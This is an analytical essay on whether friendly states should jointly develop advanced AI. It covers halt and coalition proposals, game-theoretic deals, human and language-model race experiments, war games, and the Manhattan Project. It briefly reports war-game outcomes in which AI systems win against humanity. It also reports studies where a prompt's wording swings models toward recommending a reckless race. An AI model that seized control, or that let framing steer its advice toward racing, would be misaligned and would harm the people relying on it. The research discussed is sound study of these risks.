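Barnett and Scher based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The ratings for a halt seem to assume it has already succeeded, since they list the difficulty of arranging one separately. They do not rate an allied project, but on their view it would probably share the national project's high risk of losing control, because nobody in any country knows how to align a superintelligence. Which country builds one therefore matters little to MIRI, though it matters more to someone who thinks a careful developer would probably succeed.

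MIRI does not rule out joint development forever. Scher and colleagues suggest the halt could end once researchers have reliably solved alignment problems for years and countries have created a globally monitored project to continue development.

### A coalition that outsiders can join

An open coalition, which would start with a few willing countries and let the rest join later, might be less frightening to those outside it. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that a coalition that built a decisive AGI first would threaten every country outside it, just as a single state would. It recommends moving towards cooperation in achievable steps that countries can verify, so that none has reason to develop AI alone and in secret.

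Under Forethought's plan, any country could apply to buy a stake. Refusing a willing applicant would count as a major decision, so the United States could not shut China out on its own. But newcomers could never outvote the United States and would not get the founders' power to switch off data centres, so China might reasonably see membership as a promise to accept American control.

Giving newcomers an equal say would make the offer more attractive, but members could disagree more often than in a small group, and more governments would have access to secrets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for a coalition of democracies rather than one of all countries, because the first AGI project might in effect become a world government. To reassure everyone else, it proposes that the arrangement be temporary and that outsiders get large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty.

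### Whether a club of friends is enough

The main argument against joint development by friendly states is that their restraint does not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years unless they enforced it elsewhere.

A club with a longer lead could wait longer, but perhaps not for the full length of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. If the leader was at that level seven months ago but the follower advances one and a half times as fast as the leader did, the leader can stop for less than five months. A follower can move faster partly because it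 learns from the leader's discoveries. It could also move more slowly than the leader did, which would give the leader more time.

Critics of a universal agreement reply that a club is at least achievable. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the halt they propose does not exist. They also accept that it would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, cost industry a great deal, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, finds that radical schemes can win broad support. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control.

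MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers that enemies have worked together when they faced something worse, as Athens and Sparta did against Persia, the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, and the two sides of the Chinese civil war against Japan. These cases show that cooperation does not require friendship. They are weaker evidence that China and the United States would cooperate over AI, because the list includes only coalitions that formed, and most of them faced a visible army. MIRI acknowledges that the danger from superintelligence is less clear, but expects it to become clearer.

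Verification is the other difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, whereas a forbidden calculation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. Chips that report or block forbidden uses might solve this, but could take years to develop. Scher and colleagues think existing methods would be enough for now, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would find existing chips, watch new ones leave the factories and put inspectors where the chips are in use. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements.

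A club of friendly states would face much of the same verification problem. Forethought's plan gives benefits only to outsiders that verifiably stay below the training limit, so somebody would still have to check what China was doing with its chips. Checking would be easier than under MIRI's plan, because Forethought's limit is much higher and large training runs are easier to spot than small ones. But a club that could not check its rivals would not know whether it was safe to pause.

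### Buying a laggard's restraint

Checks reveal whether a rival is holding back, but the rival also needs a reason to do so. The technology-sharing deal in *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, could give it one. Their model works like this:

- In each period, a state can pay for research. It may make a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
- Each discovery brings a steady benefit. The leader gets all of it while it alone has the discovery, and half if both states have it.
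- Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.
- Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets new technology without paying for research. The leader gives up half the benefit of whatever it shares, but it is certain to win and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents.

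A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to agree, because it gives up less, and the leader less willing, because it has less to fear from a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard refuses the deal because it might still win. If the leader is two ahead, both accept. If it is three or more ahead, the leader refuses because it no longer needs to make concessions.

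Higher stakes can make such a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as bad in their model, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never share because it no longer feared a race enough. If profits from ordinary AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If those profits are very large compared with the harm from accidents, no deal is possible at any gap.

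Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard not to race, but this may not work because the gap between them keeps growing. Once the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier, and so on until neither is willing to begin. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take it and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems by keeping the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats. Money can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries come slowly and the payments would last a long time.

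This is a problem for Forethought's plan. The profits, restricted access to models and promises of good treatment it offers are closer to payments than to shared knowledge. The project is meant to get decisively ahead, and the further ahead it gets, the less an excluded China could do if members broke their promises. China would have reason to worry about this before agreeing to anything. Under MIRI's halt, both powers keep their chips, so each could start again if the other cheated. Scher and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger, because a country that broke the halt could move quickly, but it may also deter both sides from cheating.

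Stafford and Trager find that a deal can hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that accidents are harmful enough or transformative AI is far enough away. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule instead. But the leader may have a run of bad luck and find nothing to share, and the laggard will take this for cheating.

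The model assumes that accidents on the way to transformative AI do limited harm and that the transformative system itself is always safe, so it leaves out the danger that matters most for extinction. The deal could reduce the risk of losing control by letting the leader work without a rival close behind, but it would not make the leader careful. The deal works best when each new discovery is unlikely to be the last, so it might fail as superintelligence approached.

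Sharing technology can also make a laggard more dangerous. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of the same studies finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Sharing only the harmless part would be harder with AI, because methods that improve ordinary products often improve the most powerful systems too.

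## Experiments with players, and war games

The arguments so far rest on assumptions about how people behave when they compete. Researchers have tested some of these by paying volunteers to take part in a simulated AI race and giving language models the same task. Officials and experts have also acted out AI crises in war games, in which players make decisions for governments or companies and then face the consequences.

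### Paying people to race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of whether they understood the rules. The race works like this:

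- Each participant runs a company and competes with one anonymous rival.
- In each round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They then see what the other chose.
- A round pays 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
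- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine.
- Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
- A winner, or a player who ties, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

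These rules create a strong incentive to take at least a little risk. Suppose one participant chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds and the other never does. The first wins by half a step and, even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, has only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The winner can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both had always chosen Safe. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, they can end up much worse off, as the table shows. The expected earnings are calculated from the rules for a nine-round race, and the last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

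| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But people took almost exactly the same risks at 60 and 90 percent, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

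People did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them. About 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with the 60 percent maximum, so the difference could partly reflect who took part. The difference is not statistically significant in the regressions, which account for nationality.

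### Copying a rival and falling behind

The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for this effect is 0.607 for someone who had just chosen Safe. An opponent's unsafe move therefore multiplies that person's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't) by e^0.607, or about 1.8. If they would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, they would choose it about 65 percent of the time after seeing an opponent do so.

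The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. The coefficient there is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so even the larger figure does not prove that one unsafe move caused the next.

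The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again. The first pattern fits the theory that a capable player who is behind will gamble, but a firm conclusion would need a new experiment designed to test it.

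People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. A simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han helps to explain why the first choice could matter. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. If two copiers both start with Safe, they choose Safe for the whole race. If both start with Unsafe, they always choose Unsafe, and if they start differently, they take turns choosing Unsafe. When the simulation strongly favours strategies that earn more, the copier that starts with Safe comes to dominate at a maximum risk of 90 percent. Real participants were much less careful, and the simulation resembles them only when a lot of randomness is added.

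### What this means for friends

If developers do copy each other, friendship could help because two governments that expect restraint from each other are more likely to start with it, and each careful move then gives the other a reason to continue. But copying also means that one careless partner can undo the other's caution. Friendly countries would therefore want to see each other's safety decisions early and have a way to forgive a lapse before others copy it.

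The experiment did not test the effect of friendliness, because all the participants were strangers who could not talk to each other, and the prize was the same throughout. In a race of average length, a loser kept at most about 15 percent of what a winner could collect. That is an enmity of at least 0.85 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. A direct test could give the loser a larger share of the prize in some races, or compare pairs of friends with pairs of strangers.

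In the experiment, a reckless winner could also lose everything, but the loser kept any earnings from the rounds. Extinction would kill everyone, including those who had been careful. If the danger were shared in this way, people might copy an unsafe rival less to avoid adding to it, or they might become more desperate to win before the rival caused a disaster. The experiment cannot show which would happen, and players who stood to lose about £2 would not feel what a government would feel in either case.

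### Language models in the same race

Governments may ask AI systems for advice during a real race, so it matters how the systems would play. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper.

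Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, but the models varied widely. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

Even a model with a human-like average did not play like a typical group of people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among the human participants. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two of these patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

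The models also differed in what they reacted to. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the total for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's position in the race mattered far more to its choices. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stated risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The payments roughly favor this strategy, since two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones at 10 percent and lose nearly everything at 90 percent.

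A short instruction could change a model's play more than any of this. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So a leader who wanted to race could probably get an AI adviser to recommend it, perhaps without noticing that the wording of the question had determined the answer. Pham and colleagues also wrote prompts in which executives believe either that rivals do better through mutual restraint or that one can gain only at the other's expense. These prompts come closest to testing the effect of friendship, but the reported results concern attitudes to risk.

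Two of the models also played the race with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually mean more danger, and these figures neither clearly support that nor count much against it. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of players, and the payments changed along with the number of players.

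With its ordinary prompt, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When instructed to seek risk, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurs because unsafe moves are faster, so the most reckless players tend to end up in front. Any attempt to learn from real companies whether leading makes a developer careful has the same problem, because recklessness may have helped put the leader in front.

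Some of the models may not have fully understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 percent. In another test, changing the story around the game shifted play by up to 34 percentage points, although the rules stayed the same. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were not among the seven and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

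### AI advice in other crises

Models also differ from one another outside this game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented high-stakes dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

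Across all the dilemmas, the models failed to choose what was best for both sides together 39 percent of the time. The table shows how often a model made that choice in two of the six kinds of game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma (which Cobben and colleagues call a stag hunt).

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
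| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

A low score in the first column can still reflect good advice. A minister who asks how to protect one country may want an adviser that puts that country first, and in a prisoner's dilemma that means racing. The low scores in the second column are more worrying for friendly states. If both sides would hold back, an adviser that recommends racing makes its own client worse off too. Two allies that consulted such systems could end up in a race that neither wanted. Cobben and colleagues found that changes to the game could improve the results by up to 31 percent, and adding a mediator worked best.

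AI advisers can also be more cautious than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a war game in which a human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council in the same crisis over Taiwan. The human team consistently escalated and signalled that it was willing to confront China directly. The AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The human team's priorities also shifted from immediate provocations to long-term strategy, while the AI's stayed almost the same. This was a single exercise in December 2024, with a much older system than governments could use now, and another model might have played quite differently.

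### War games about an AI race

War games lack the controls of an experiment but allow a much richer story. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that began in 2018, participants play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. Its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over about four years. Because the exercise is designed to simulate a race, the number of games in which a race formed would mostly reflect that design.

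Comparing different versions of one game is more informative. In two sessions of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a different government was the cautious one. In one session, American leaders were more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected real leaders to be. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent leaders, who would accept neither extinction nor American dominance. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily.

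China had much less leverage in that game than the United States did. This fits the point that a laggard can give up its own programme but cannot make the leader stop, whereas a leader that slows down also removes the laggard's best reason to hurry. It suggests that the influence of America's allies over American decisions could matter more than anything they build themselves. But there were only two sessions, and the exercise sets the AI's goals partly by chance, so the outcomes might have depended as much on luck as on who was cautious.

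### Choosing between a race and an understanding

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the US president. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

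Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to take steps that could destabilise relations with China, and to bypass the government's normal procedures to act in time.

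The same disagreement divides Aschenbrenner from his critics. The players could not settle it because they could not easily check whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company had really built AGI. Many wanted the government to have its own experts who could judge such claims quickly. Without them, a company that wanted public money would have a reason to exaggerate, and officials might start racing because of a false alarm.

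Predd and colleagues' scenario begins with China already committed to a crash programme, so it cannot show whether a race would have started without that programme. No player had to make China's decisions, so an understanding with China that appealed to American players might still fail once Chinese leaders were asked to accept it.

### Allies in a crisis

Exercises in Europe come closer to the problems friendly states face. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks, and the government had backed the company that made it. In the second half, another developer released an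 equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the government had over the first company was then of little use.

One of the main debates was whether officials should share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Sharing it only with allies protects secrets but leaves other countries exposed to a model that crosses borders. The officials also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, so even friendly governments would have needed agreed procedures. They wanted arrangements that governments could activate at once.

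To act against FlowGPT's maker, the government would have had to admit its own failure and damage a company it regarded as a strategic asset. It also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks except by asking the company. Allies that jointly owned an AI developer could face the same conflict, and each might hesitate to be the one that stopped the work. Partners with independent experts and real power to object could make this less likely, which is a reason to take the voting rules in a plan like Forethought's seriously.

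Officials from each country played separately, so the three sessions do not show how allies would behave towards one another. The sessions also concerned cybercrime, a form of misuse far removed from human extinction.

### Possibilities, not probabilities

War games are good at revealing moves and problems that planners have missed. If officials in a single game find that a treaty takes too long to negotiate in a crisis, that shows the problem is possible and worth preparing for, but not how likely it is. In one account of RAND's series, Girven calls the games a "growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AI policy". They are better evidence of how people reason under uncertainty than of what would happen.

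The designers of a war game decide much of the outcome in advance by choosing how fast AI improves, whether the first AGI brings a decisive advantage, and whether a pause makes the technology safer. Players have much more reason to race if the rules make AGI decisive. Running more sessions with the same rules would make the results more consistent, but it would not make the rules more realistic. Players also know that nobody will die, so some may take risks to make the game more interesting.

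The small number of runs is a separate problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in RAND's series, covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. These are large efforts for war games, but the samples are statistically small. An outcome with a 39 percent chance of happening in each run still has about a 5 percent chance of never happening in six independent runs. With 43 runs, an outcome with a chance of about 7 percent is equally likely to be missed. Arguments about whether a bloc should race often depend on differences of one or two percentage points, which are too small for this many runs to detect reliably.

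Designers could still use a game to measure the effect of friendship within its own rules by running one scenario many times and randomly choosing Britain or China as the country close to building AGI. If teams facing Britain skipped fewer safety checks, more runs would make chance a less likely explanation, though the size of the difference would still depend on the scenario. None of the games described above varied the rival this way.

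## The atomic bomb as a case of allied development

The United States, Britain and Canada pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. This is the best-documented case of friendly countries developing a dangerous technology together, and it also shows what they did once the enemy they feared was gone.

### How the allies pooled their work

Britain was ahead on the theory at first. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the British sent a report of their results to Washington in 1941, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the US government to make a serious effort. The British also pointed out that a uranium bomb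 needs fast neutrons, which the American team had overlooked for two years, and the Americans corrected a British mistake about using graphite in reactors.

Even in wartime the exchange was fragile. According to the encyclopaedia article *Quebec Agreement*, President Roosevelt agreed in December 1942 to tell Britain only what it could use during the war, even if this held back the American project. He and Winston Churchill restored cooperation in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the terms:

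- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would tell anyone else about it without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.
- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work and allocate scarce materials.

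Scientists working on the same problem would exchange everything they knew, but the committee had to approve any sharing of designs for large plants.

The Allies got the bomb sooner by pooling their efforts. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had one during the war without British help. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, called British help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without Britain's active interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

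Ord describes no case in which the United States or Britain skipped a precaution to beat the other. This fits the race models but is weak evidence for them, because wartime Britain lacked the industry to produce the material for a bomb and so could not have raced.

### The ally that was left out

The Soviet Union was an ally too, and the United States was sending it huge amounts of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet agents called the atomic secrets they stole "Super Lend-Lease" and shipped them through the same airfield as the Lend-Lease goods. They recruited physicists mostly by appealing to the good of the world, which worked better than money. Ord cites a Soviet estimate of 10,000 pages of stolen material, which probably saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

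Some of the leaks came through the partnership, but a purely national project would also have leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who travelled with the British mission to the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed documents about the design of the plutonium bomb. Two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also spies, and a British official had given Moscow a summary of his country's research in September 1941, before the Quebec Agreement.

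The partners gave Moscow reason for suspicion. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. A spy had reported their effort to secure it to Moscow, probably in February 1945, while all three countries were still fighting Germany.

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. Ord believes Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, whereas *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes that Bohr mainly made the president see him as a possible security risk. Churchill refused, and that was enough to block the proposal because the Quebec Agreement required both countries' consent to share information about the bomb with anyone else. Such a rule protects allies from each other's leaks, but it can also stop one of them from approaching an outsider.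 In hindsight, the offer would have given away little, since the Soviet Union already had the secrets.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone, whichever country had set off the bomb. This danger resembled a loss of control over AI more closely than any other danger of the time.

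Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity.

The scientists immediately calculated whether an atomic explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, judged this very improbable. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not rule it out completely. They went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. James Conant, a senior official who watched it, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

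Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, after the test. They deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen would fuse and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s and found it even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

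The scientists took the danger seriously and reached the right answer. Ord objects that secrecy prevented any outside review and that the people checking the work wanted the bomb to go ahead. He thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1 percent, and doubts that it was. In 1954, with more time and knowledge, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

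Ord suggests that a separate team could have analysed the problem independently. Britain had physicists who could have done this, but by the time of Trinity some of the best were at Los Alamos, working under the same secrecy towards the same goal. An allied AI project could lose independent checks in the same way unless its members kept some of their experts outside it.

### After Germany dropped out

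Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for both the British and the American programmes, but the major American effort began at about the time Germany mostly abandoned its own. Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942, and according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

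The allies did not know this, partly because they did little spying on the German programme, even though they repeatedly sabotaged its supply of heavy water. The United States made no great effort to find out how far Germany had got until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. Although Britain and the United States shared their research, they held the same false belief about the German programme.

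Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test took place about ten weeks later. By then the project had another purpose. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt had discussed using the bomb against Japan, and the war in the Pacific was still going on. The United States had also spent most of the project's eventual cost of about $1.8 billion. Some of the scientists tried to prevent the bombing or to have Japan warned first, but failed.

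*Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) points out that the American and British governments both formally authorised the atomic bombings, as the Quebec Agreement required. The British government had a veto and chose not to use it. Forethought's plan for an allied AI project includes shutdown switches in several countries, but these would likewise stop dangerous work only if one of the governments wanted to stop it.

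The United States also kept building bombs after Japan surrendered. It was the only nuclear power until August 1949, a much longer lead than American companies now have in AI. Its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader would pause, though American officials had less reason to pause than the leader in AI would, since building more bombs does not make the stored ones harder to control.

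### How Britain and France got their own bombs

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the war. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada's prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what this meant. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee expected help with building plants because Britain had given up its projects at home during the war. Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. American officials did not want plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and feared that a new agreement with Britain would harm United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy.

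In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sending nuclear information to other countries. The Senate had never seen the Quebec Agreement. According to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act."

Britain had started working towards a bomb before the Act, so the Act did not cause the British programme. A chronology from the British Academy shows that ministers authorised a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act. In October 1946 two ministers objected that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." A secret committee approved work on the weapon in January 1947, at its only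 meeting.

Bevin's remark suggests that he wanted a British bomb for the standing and independence it would bring, and friendship between countries does not remove that motive. Britain did not build its bomb out of fear that America would use one against it. If America had shared more, Britain might have felt less urgency to build a bomb, but it would also have found one easier to build.

France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, although physicists in Paris had published some of the most important early papers on chain reactions. It tested a bomb in 1960. Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers:

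| Country | First atomic bomb | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |

The United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped develop the bomb. This delayed Britain more than the Soviet Union, which had stolen the research and tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain did.

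Britain did have strong leverage through its share of uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947. Under the agreement of January 1948 it obtained most of the ore, and Britain received information in nine areas. The agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto over the bomb's use. Allies that supply chips or chipmaking equipment for AI could face a similar choice between access to the technology and a say in how others use it.

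### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union. In March 1946 a group of experts that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

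Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He called it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the later stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse, with countries destroying all atomic weapons within three months and the veto remaining in place. That December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

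*International Control of Powerful Technology* attributes the failure of international control to so many causes that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, and some American generals were calling for such an attack. A Soviet adviser thought any international authority would "in reality" probably be American. China might think the same of Forethought's project.

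The friendship between the United States and Britain did not reassure the Soviet Union, but it may not have made matters much worse. The Soviet Union would also have feared a purely American bomb, and the two sides were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

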